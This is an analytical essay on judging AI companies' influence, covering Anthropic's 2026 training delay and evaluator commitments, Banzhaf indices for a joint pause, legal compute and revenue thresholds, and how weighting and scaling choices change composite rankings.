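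News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay to pre-training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because Anthropic had already trained a newer model than the one it released in November, and delaying the next training run wouldn't stop it from selling that newer model.

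OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). They were proposing rules for companies to agree on together, a much smaller step than postponing one of OpenAI's own training runs.

If no rival waits, the formula above gives a rough estimate of the effect of Anthropic's delay. With a lead of one to two months, a six-week delay would hold back the best available AI by roughly four to six weeks. The real effect may be smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will make up some of the lost time, and because a rival may have a better unreleased model. It is too early to know whether the delay will lead to anyone overtaking Anthropic.

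Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the view that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. If investors don't punish a short delay, other companies have less reason to fear one.

Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Fourteen days at one company would change very little, but the trial could have a large effect if it showed legislators that a longer wait was practical.

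### Commitments that others copied

Anthropic has set precedents before. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards as its models reached specified levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) claims that the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require large developers to publish such frameworks.

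The order of events supports Anthropic's claim, although Google DeepMind's framework came out in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google would probably have published something anyway. Anthropic more likely influenced the form of their policies, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

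The 2026 offer to host embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, is a clearer case. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) credits Amodei with starting the conversation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that by the end of the month all six signatories of the White House accord had agreed in principle to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

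Delivery has been slower and less equal. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details for Anthropic, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives them for OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced 15 October | Agreements signed 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR, with more limited roles for SecureBio and Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
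| Access | Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal systems, but no customer data or model architecture | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions | Apollo can publish, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information |

thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo faces an extra restriction. It can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In October OpenAI also fired three employees, two of whom believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

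Anthropic's record has problems too. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic removed from METR's November report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

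Anthropic's offer therefore seems to have led to a matching promise almost at once and a weaker version in practice two months later. It is unclear how much this changes the safety of AI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test.

### How Anthropic judges its own influence

Under its original policy, Anthropic had to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. It dropped this requirement in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

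Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), makes a judgement about counterfactual influence when it argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

The remaining commitments follow the same logic. They concern models that could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or that dramatically speed up AI progress by automating research.

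- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic has promised to wait when waiting would gain time or when its rivals are also being careful. It has not promised to wait if a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

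The argument is plausible, given how short the leads are, but it is also convenient for a company that would lose a great deal of money by stopping. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, noted that Anthropic wasn't lowering any of its existing safeguards, but described its initial reaction as rather negative. Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken a commitment, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make one if Anthropic couldn't. If other developers decide against making commitments for that reason, dropping the pledge also set a precedent, and Anthropic underestimated its influence.

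Other developers can use the same argument. Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Both may be right about their own companies, but if every developer reasons this way, none will stop, even when stopping together would make a large difference.

In November, Anthropic then delayed a training run by six weeks on its own. This suggests that the company now sees more value in acting first than its February explanation implied. It isn't quite a reversal, since the delay is short enough that Anthropic may remain among the leading developers.

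In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the broader claim that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. As one example, he says that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

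Amodei concedes that being ahead gives Anthropic more power to raise other firms' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. His critics put more weight on the speedup. Some of the safety researchers who broke with Anthropic in 2026 argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. An assessment that counted only the safety policies other firms copied, or only the faster progress, could be wrong even about whether Anthropic's overall influence is good or bad.

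### Pivotal firms

When a pause needs several companies, a firm matters if it is pivotal, meaning that its joining or leaving decides whether the pause succeeds. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. It said that the leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

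The Banzhaf index measures how often a member is decisive, meaning that a group large enough to succeed would fail without that member. A member's index is the number of possible groups in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members. The index is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to study unequal voting systems.

Suppose five labs had the following compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents: DeepMind 2.0, OpenAI 1.7, Meta 1.1, Anthropic 1.0 and xAI 0.65. These are rounded guesses based on Epoch AI's May estimates, and they add up to 6.45 million. A joint pause that needed 75% of this compute would have to cover at least 4.84 million H100-equivalents, and one that needed 70% would have to cover at least 4.52 million.

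| Group that pauses | Compute | Decisive at 75% | Decisive at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 6.45 | DeepMind, OpenAI | DeepMind |
| All except xAI | 5.80 | All four | DeepMind, OpenAI |
| All except Anthropic | 5.45 | All four | DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta |
| All except Meta | 5.35 | All four | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta | 4.80 | Too small | All three |
| All except OpenAI | 4.75 | Too small | All four |
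| DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | 4.70 | Too small | All three |

No other group is large enough. At 75% there are 14 decisive positions. DeepMind and OpenAI hold four each, and Meta, Anthropic and xAI hold two each. At 70% there are 19 decisive positions. DeepMind holds seven, OpenAI five, Meta and Anthropic three each, and xAI one.

| Lab | Share of compute | Banzhaf index at 75% | Banzhaf index at 70% |
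|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 31.0% | 28.6% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI | 26.4% | 28.6% | 26.3% |
| Meta | 17.1% | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| Anthropic | 15.5% | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| xAI | 10.1% | 14.3% | 5.3% |

With a 75% requirement, xAI is as pivotal as Meta, although it has much less compute. Lowering the requirement to 70% cuts xAI's index by almost two-thirds and gives DeepMind a veto that no other lab has. A firm's importance to an agreement can therefore depend as much on the terms as on the firm's size.

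The results are also sensitive to the compute estimates. Epoch AI's September medians put OpenAI slightly ahead of DeepMind. With these medians, the figures at 75% stay the same, but at 70% OpenAI and DeepMind tie at 27.3% and neither has a veto.

The index treats every combination of labs as equally likely, which is unrealistic because some labs are much more willing to pause than others. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI would both join. At a 70% threshold, adding DeepMind would be enough, and Meta and xAI together couldn't replace it. At 75%, DeepMind would still be essential, but either Meta or xAI would also have to join. Someone trying to arrange a pause would then learn more by asking what would persuade Google than by consulting the index.

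The example also omits governments, although one government could order all five labs to stop or forbid them from making an agreement. In June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Chinese developers are missing too. If they are four to seven months behind and could keep improving without American models to learn from, a year-long joint pause covering 75% of the compute at five American labs would still give them time to take the lead.

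### Estimating what nobody can observe

The obvious objection to all of this is that nobody can observe what would have happened if a firm had acted differently. Anthropic offered to host evaluators in 2026, for example, but a determined critic can always say that OpenAI would have done the same anyway, and a determined admirer can deny it.

Comparing firms can still rule out some explanations. Google and Meta signed the same accord as OpenAI. If they bring in evaluators on similar terms, pressure from the White House probably mattered more than rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. If they don't, Anthropic's offer looks more important, though OpenAI also had to respond to the Hugging Face breach.

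A company's stated reasons are also useful evidence, particularly when they are specific enough to check. OpenAI said its November agreements fulfilled its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise. If we accept that explanation, Anthropic deserves less of the credit. But a company may prefer to say it is keeping a promise to the president rather than copying a competitor, and Amodei's proposal came before the accord.

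It also helps to write down predictions in advance. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and its training delay is due to end that month at the earliest. Anyone who records now when they expect OpenAI and Google to release their next models, and what safety policies they expect them to adopt, can later compare those predictions with what the companies do.

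## Combining measures into a list or ranking

The leading firm depends on the measure. Google owns the most chips, Anthropic had a narrow lead in models in November 2026, and Meta spends the most on lobbying. An assessor who needs a single judgement can combine such findings with a threshold, a composite ranking or a profile. A threshold includes every firm that reaches a set minimum on one or more measures. A composite ranking orders firms by the weighted sum of their scores on several measures. A profile shows the measures side by side and leaves readers to weigh them. TIME's editors relied on judgement for their list rather than any of these methods.

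### Thresholds in law

Legislators like thresholds because a company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it.

| Law | Test of the model | Test of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for models with "systemic risk") | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | None |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations | For the stricter duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates |
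| EU Digital Markets Act | None | EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold, but the developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 would have exceeded the threshold, but Google's PaLM 2 would not have. Because the threshold depends on training compute rather than chip ownership, it covers a start-up that rents enough chips for one large training run. It would not cover Oracle, even if Oracle owned a million H100-equivalents, as long as the company trained no large model of its own.

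The three American states use almost the same test. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls Illinois's definitions "materially identical" to those of the other two. California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ operations, as well as the original training run. Every developer above that threshold has to report serious incidents, but only those that also meet the revenue test have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

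Counting affiliates' revenue matters for SpaceXAI. In *Ranking the AI Giants*, an analysis for the investment data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) put SpaceXAI's sales of Grok to software developers at about $500 million a year, which is right at the threshold. Adding SpaceX's revenue brings the total well above it.

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses revenue instead of spending. The change could matter for a company like Safe Superintelligence, a research start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had no revenue when Rolfes assessed it. If it trained a large enough model, the original law would probably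 have treated it as a large developer, but under the current text it would avoid the stricter duties while it had no revenue. California's legislators also acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claims that no current model meets the 10²⁶ threshold and that today's training runs fall several orders of magnitude short. The gap can't be that large, because GPT-4 had already reached a fifth of the threshold in 2023. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models now exceed the threshold, and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.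 The estimate of five to eight companies is still plausible, but it will probably soon be out of date.

A fixed training-compute threshold covers more models each year, many of them well behind the frontier by then. California therefore requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell beforehand that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. These questions are useful for any threshold, including one an assessor sets for private use.

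The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, selects a very different group. Its thresholds, summarised in the Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act*, identify "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. In 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't rely on numerical thresholds alone. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services miss those thresholds, though together they have about 55% of the European market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way...*. A cloud service's direct customers are mostly businesses, so the number of monthly users is probably a poor measure of its importance. In June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that both services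 are gatekeepers, as The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported. Sources quoted in The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* expected a final decision in November but said it could be delayed.

### Adding intent to the test

Legal thresholds are based on what a company has built or earned. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, also considered companies' goals. In *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (Nesov, 2025), he counted five companies that, in June 2025, had enough compute for frontier training and were trying to build AGI: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

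Nesov's compute requirement rises with the frontier.

| Year | Frontier training system | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $5–7 billion |
| 2025 | 100,000 chips of Nvidia's GB200 generation | $7–11 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 chips of that generation or its successor | $35–45 billion |

If one of the newer chips does the work of 2.5 H100s, the requirement grew about tenfold in two years. Nesov considered only Google and OpenAI certain to meet it in 2026, though he thought the other three plausibly would. Such forecasts can go wrong quickly. A later note in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts Google and Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in 2026–2027 at serving very large models to all their users, because of Google's newest chips.

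The intent requirement excludes cloud companies that own many chips but mostly rent them to others. But intent is hard to check from outside, and it can change quickly. Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI left it free to pursue AGI alone, so it could now join Nesov's list by changing its plans, without buying more chips.

Safe Superintelligence has the intent but not the compute, so the test excludes it. A reply under the post argued that even a major new idea might not make up for this, because ideas leak or competitors rediscover them, and the competitors already have the chips. If that argument is wrong, the test leaves out a firm that could matter a great deal.

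| Company | Digital Markets Act gatekeeper | Among Brookings' examples for SB 53 | Nesov's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No, but probably covered | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, ByteDance | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | No |

Nvidia's row is a warning against using any of these tests as a general list of important AI companies.

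### How a composite ranking works

Unlike a threshold, which only selects firms, a composite ranking puts them in order. The assessor has to make several choices to produce one, and even a choice that seems technical can determine the result.

This example compares four firms on two measures, both in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The figures for compute use are the rounded May figures from the joint pause example.

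| Firm | Compute owned | Frontier compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1.0 |

The assessor first puts both measures on a common scale. One method divides each figure by the highest in its column. Meta then scores 0.46 for ownership and 0.55 for use, and OpenAI scores 0 and 0.85. The next step is to choose weights. If ownership has weight *w* and use has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

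Meta: 0.46*w* + 0.55(1 − *w*)

OpenAI: 0.85(1 − *w*)

Meta overtakes OpenAI when 0.46*w* exceeds 0.30(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above about 39%. Google ranks first whatever the weights because it leads on both measures.

Another common method, min–max scaling, gives the lowest firm in each column 0 and the highest 1. The ownership scores stay the same because the lowest figure was already zero. But for use, OpenAI now scores 0.70, Meta 0.10 and Anthropic 0, as if Anthropic had no compute. Meta now overtakes OpenAI only when 0.46*w* exceeds 0.60(1 − *w*), which happens when ownership has more than about 57% of the weight. With equal weights, OpenAI is therefore second, whereas Meta was second under the first method.

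Under min–max scaling, adding a firm can also reverse the order of two others. Suppose the assessor adds xAI, with 0.55 million owned and 0.65 million used. xAI comes last, but it lowers the minimum for use, which raises Meta's score on that measure from 0.10 to 0.33 and OpenAI's only from 0.70 to 0.78. With equal weights, Meta now beats OpenAI by 0.40 to 0.39, although neither firm's own figures have changed.

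Dividing by the maximum avoids this problem unless the new firm sets a new maximum. It suits quantities with a real zero, such as chips or dollars. The Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary zero point, so an assessor who includes its scores might first convert them into months behind the leader.

A ranking also needs a rule for missing data. OpenAI's zero for ownership is close to a known fact, but Alibaba's figure is unknown because Epoch AI groups Chinese buyers together. Entering zero would lower Alibaba's score because of a gap in Epoch's data. Averaging only the available measures would let a company raise its score by hiding its worst result. It is more honest to publish the range of possible totals. If a firm scores 0.8 on two of three equally weighted measures and the third is missing, its total could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.87.

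### The AI Daily Brief's ranking

*AI Power Rankings* (2026), by the podcast and newsletter The AI Daily Brief, is a useful example because its scoring method is public. It scored eight companies on how well placed they were to "own the next phase" of AI. This is a business question, and none of the nine categories covers influence on laws. Compute was worth 20 of the 100 points; enterprise position and control of platforms were worth 15 each; and consumer position, models, momentum and brand were worth 10 each. A "wedge", meaning an asset that others can't easily copy, and an "X-factor" were worth 5 each.

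The host scored the companies, then collected scores and suggested weights from Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. ChatGPT's suggested weights moved points from compute to models and momentum. Gemini's gave more weight to compute and enterprise and much less to consumers, which put Microsoft above Google in its ranking.

To make the effect of the weights clearer, the last column shows where each company would rank if the host kept his scores but used each model's weights in turn.

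| Company | Host's score | Host's rank | Range of ranks with the models' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74 | 1 (tie) | 1–2 |
| Google | 74 | 1 (tie) | 1–3 |
| Anthropic | 70 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Amazon | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 62 | 5 | 5 |
| xAI | 61 | 6 | 6–8 |
| Meta | 60 | 7 | 6–8 |
| Apple | 58 | 8 | 7–8 |

Microsoft stays fifth even with Gemini's weights, so its first place in Gemini's ranking depended on Gemini's high scores for it as well as on the weights. With the original weights, the four models gave Microsoft 84.9 points on average, 22.9 more than the host did. Much of that gap comes from differences in judgement. In The AI Daily Brief's *AI Lab Power Rankings* (2026), the host argued that being an established business supplier is worth less than people think, and he gave Google only 8 of the 15 enterprise points. Testing different weights would not reveal this disagreement.

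Who sets the weights may also matter. On the host's scores, ChatGPT's weights help OpenAI more than any other company, and Claude's weights help Anthropic most. But Gemini's weights lower Google's total, and Grok's lower xAI's. Four cases are too few to show a bias, but letting a ranked company or its product choose the weights would be unwise.

Grok's changes to the weights add up to −1 instead of 0, so the maximum total is 99 points. This mistake can't change the order because the same weights apply to every firm. The host also gave xAI 8 out of 5 for its X-factor because of Elon Musk, and this mistake does affect the order. Capping the score at 5 moves xAI from sixth to a tie for last with Apple.

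Firms can also get the same score for different reasons. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI each scored 5 out of 10 for models. Amazon and Microsoft did so because they had access to other companies' models, and xAI because its own models were competent but trailed the best.

Rolfes' composite for PitchBook gives revenue quality 25% of the weight, computing independence 15%, and capital efficiency, governance and the durability of a firm's advantages 20% each. Anyone can recompute the totals from the published scores, and they are correct. Databricks, a data company, ranks first with 8.7 out of 10, and OpenAI ranks fourth of five with 4.8. Google, Meta and Amazon are absent because an investor can't buy their AI operations separately. The ranking might be sensible for someone choosing private shares, but it is a poor guide to which firms shape AI.

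### Double counting and zeros

Compute, revenue and capability tend to be correlated because each helps to produce the others. A ranking that gives 25% weight to each of these measures and 25% to governance influence therefore bases three-quarters of its result on something like size. The worked example above has the same flaw, since it counts DeepMind's chips twice, as owned and as used, but OpenAI's rented chips only once.

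An assessor can choose one measure from each related group or split a single weight across the group. Dropping each measure in turn also shows how much the order depends on it. Correlation alone isn't enough reason to drop a measure permanently. For example, a ranking that used compute as a proxy for capability would not have reflected the failure of Meta's Llama 4.

Adding up scores also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which isn't always appropriate. In The AI Daily Brief's ranking, Apple scored 5 out of 20 for compute and still finished only three points behind xAI, mainly because of its platform and brand. That may be fair when assessing who will bring AI to consumers, but it makes little sense when assessing who could train the next frontier model, because a platform and brand can't replace the compute needed for training.

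Multiplying the scores is stricter, since a zero on any measure makes the total zero. In the worked example, both OpenAI and Anthropic would score zero, which is absurd because they can rent what they don't own. Multiplying makes sense when a firm needs everything being measured, and adding makes sense when one thing can replace another. Nesov's test works like multiplication, because a firm with no interest in AGI fails even if it has a million chips, and so does an interested firm with no chips.

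### Reporting the range

Sensitivity analysis means changing the choices behind a result to see whether the result still holds. For a ranking, these choices include the weights, the scaling, the list of firms, the rule for missing data and the data themselves.

The ranking in the worked example depends a lot on the data. Epoch AI's September medians for compute used put OpenAI ahead of DeepMind, and Anthropic ahead of Meta. With those figures, Google no longer ranks first under every set of weights.

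| Change in order | Weight on ownership needed, dividing by the maximum | Weight needed, min–max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Meta passes OpenAI, May figures | 39% | 57% |
| Meta passes OpenAI, September figures | 48% | 68% |
| Google passes OpenAI, May figures | Always ahead | Always ahead |
| Google passes OpenAI, September figures | 8% | 18% |

An accurate summary would be that Google ranks first unless ownership gets very little weight, and that the order of OpenAI and Meta depends on that weight. This is more useful than "1. Google, 2. OpenAI, 3. Meta", because readers can see which opinion they would need to change to get a different ranking.

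When there are many measures, an assessor can draw thousands of sets of weights and data values at random from plausible ranges and report how often each firm ranks above each of the others. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen, so the assessor should also publish the ranges. Weights can also differ for good reasons, such as whether the question concerns the next two years or the next twenty, and averaging over them would then mix the answers to two different questions.

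### Keeping the measures apart

A profile can often give much of the ranking without weights. If one firm scores at least as high as another on every measure and higher on at least one, it ranks above the other under any positive weights. In the worked example, this rule determines the order of five of the six pairs with the May figures, and only the order of Meta and OpenAI depends on a judgement about weights. With the September figures, the rule determines the order of three pairs.

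A profile can also hold evidence that doesn't convert into a score.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute available to the lab, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents, 90% range) | 1.0–2.6 | 1.3–2.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Users of main AI app | 750 million a month (February 2026) | About 1.2 billion a week (November 2026) | No comparable count |
| AI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | No comparable figure | About $10 billion | $17 billion |
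| California's SB 1047 | Opposed it; governor vetoed it | Opposed it; governor vetoed it | Won several amendments |

A profile keeps gaps and mismatched units visible, whereas a composite would have to fill or hide them. But readers still weigh the rows in their heads, perhaps by looking at whichever one they find most impressive. A long profile is also hard to use. A regulator deciding which companies to inspect this year needs a cut-off, and a funder with one grant to make needs at least a rough ranking.

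The choice of method can depend on the decision it will inform. Thresholds suit rules that must apply equally to every firm above a line. Composite rankings suit cases where someone must divide limited attention among many firms and can defend the weights. For most research about influence, a profile with a few explicit comparisons is probably the safest choice.

### Influence and safety grades

A ranking by influence shows which firms' conduct matters most, while a safety grade judges that conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades firms' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and Meta a D. Those grades don't mean that Anthropic had more influence than Meta, and having many chips, which can give a firm influence, doesn't improve its safety practices.

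Adding influence and safety together produces a number with no clear meaning. A careful firm that nobody depends on could score the same as a careless one that trains the world's most capable model, though a regulator should worry far more about the careless firm. Business rankings can mix the two implicitly. The AI Daily Brief, for example, counts trust towards both enterprise position and brand, so a reputation for safety can raise a company's "power".

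An assessor can use influence to decide which firms to examine, and only then grade what those firms do. The version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final text, separates these steps in a similar way. It uses compute and revenue to determine which developers have the strictest duties. From 2028, an independent auditor with no financial interest in the developer checks each year whether it has met them.

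## Near-term and long-term questions

Weights that suit a question about next year can be quite wrong for a question about 2040. An assessor studying how AI affects today's students, patients and office workers should look mostly at reach, default settings and sales to businesses. An assessor asking who will build transformative AI, and under what rules, should look mostly at compute, technical lead and precedents that will still apply when it arrives.

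| Measure | Effect on users and workers in the next two years | Who builds transformative AI, and under what rules |
|---|---|---|
| Users and default placement | High | Low, except where users bring in revenue |
| Sales to businesses | High, especially for workers | Medium, because they pay for the next models |
| Compute | Medium, because it limits how many people a firm can serve | High |
| Technical lead | Low, if rival products are nearly as good | High, if the lead lasts |
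| Laws and precedents | High only for rules that apply soon | High, if they last |

Google's search summaries, which reach more than two billion people a month, probably affect what the public believes more than anything Anthropic sells to programmers. A two-month lead on a coding benchmark makes almost no difference to someone reading those summaries, but it could matter a great deal to the development of transformative AI if the leading firm used its better model to speed up its own research.

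For a distant question, the assessor also needs to estimate how likely a firm is to keep its present position.

### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the lead then changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks. If some of those changes were between models from the same firm, firms held the lead somewhat longer than models did. Even so, a ranking of firms by technical lead can quickly go out of date.

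The group of firms competing for the lead changes more slowly. In late 2023 the main Western contenders were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, a start-up with one of the largest models of the day. Inflection dropped out in March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of its co-founders and most of its staff. Meta is harder to classify because it fell behind with Llama 4 but is still spending heavily to catch up. Over three years, the exit rate is about 7% a year if only Inflection counts as having dropped out, and about 16% if Meta does too. These rates are very rough because they are based on only five firms.

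Chip ownership has been more stable. The five hyperscalers' combined share of the world's AI compute grew over 2024 and 2025. Fifth place looks less secure than the others. By mid-2026, SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Oracle had owned six months earlier, though Oracle has presumably bought more since. SpaceX's chips were those of xAI, a company only three years old.

Consumer platforms provide a longer record of how often leading companies lose their positions. In 2010, eight companies could reasonably have claimed to run a leading consumer platform: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Yahoo, Nokia and Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry. Five still could in 2026, which is an exit rate of about 3% a year. This list benefits from hindsight, and adding MySpace or Tencent would change the rate. The three companies that lost their positions all handled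 the arrival of modern smartphones badly, and AI could be a change of the same kind.

### Weighing two possible dates

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the date of transformative AI can matter. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance each year of leaving the frontier, a platform company has a 3% chance each year of losing its position, and transformative AI arrives in either 3 or 15 years. The chance that each firm still holds its position is then:

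| Firm | After 3 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 73% | 21% |
| Platform company | 91% | 63% |

If *p* is the probability of the near date and *r* is the firm's yearly risk of dropping out, the firm's expected relevance is

*p*(1 − *r*)³ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)¹⁵

If the near date has a 60% probability, the lab's expected relevance is 0.52 and the platform company's is 0.80, a ratio of 0.65. If the probability is 20%, the scores are 0.31 and 0.69, and the ratio falls to 0.45.

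The platform company scores higher both times because the example gives the two firms equal influence for as long as they keep their positions. But a frontier lab might have much more influence over transformative AI than a platform company. If it had twice as much, it would rank first with a 60% probability of the near date (1.30 times the platform company's score) and second with a 20% probability (0.90 times). The order switches at about 29%. Two assessors could therefore agree on everything about the two firms and still rank them differently because they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

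Forecasts of that date are unstable. In June 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was December 2032. By late October, it had moved to November 2030. The October forecast gave a 25% chance of a date before late March 2028 and a 25% chance of one after October 2036. The probability of general AI within three years was therefore between 25% and 50%, which would probably be enough to put the more influential lab first. But businesses and governments need time to adopt such a system, so transformative AI may come years after one passes Metaculus's tests, and that delay could reverse the order again.

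The example also leaves out firms that return to the frontier and firms that don't exist yet. Omitting new firms matters more for dates further in the future. An assessment in 2020 would have given no weight to Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

### Two old judgements

Discussions on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI for many years, contain old judgements about firms that an assessor can now check.

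One commenter advised someone whose company hoped to form a close partnership with Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The commenter thought Amazon was much further from developing AGI than the other two, since it had no publicly known advanced AGI project, and suggested that this might be a reason to choose it. The advice probably dates from 2022 or the first half of 2023. The commenter discusses training large language models but says that Amazon rarely comes up in conversations about AGI, which would have been odd to write after Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023.

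By the end of 2025, much of Anthropic's compute was on Amazon's campus in Indiana. According to Epoch AI, the two companies agreed in April 2026 to expand further, aiming to have a gigawatt of Amazon's chips running for Anthropic during the year. A company that had chosen Amazon to keep away from AGI would have partnered with one of the main suppliers to AGI development.

The commenter was right about Amazon's own research, which still hasn't produced a leading model. They also allowed that Amazon's cloud might become more important for training large models, and it did. But they relied on Amazon's role at the time, which was a weak basis for guiding a partnership that could last for years. Amazon already had the money, the data centres and its own chip designs, so measuring its capacity would have been a better guide than listing who was working on AGI.

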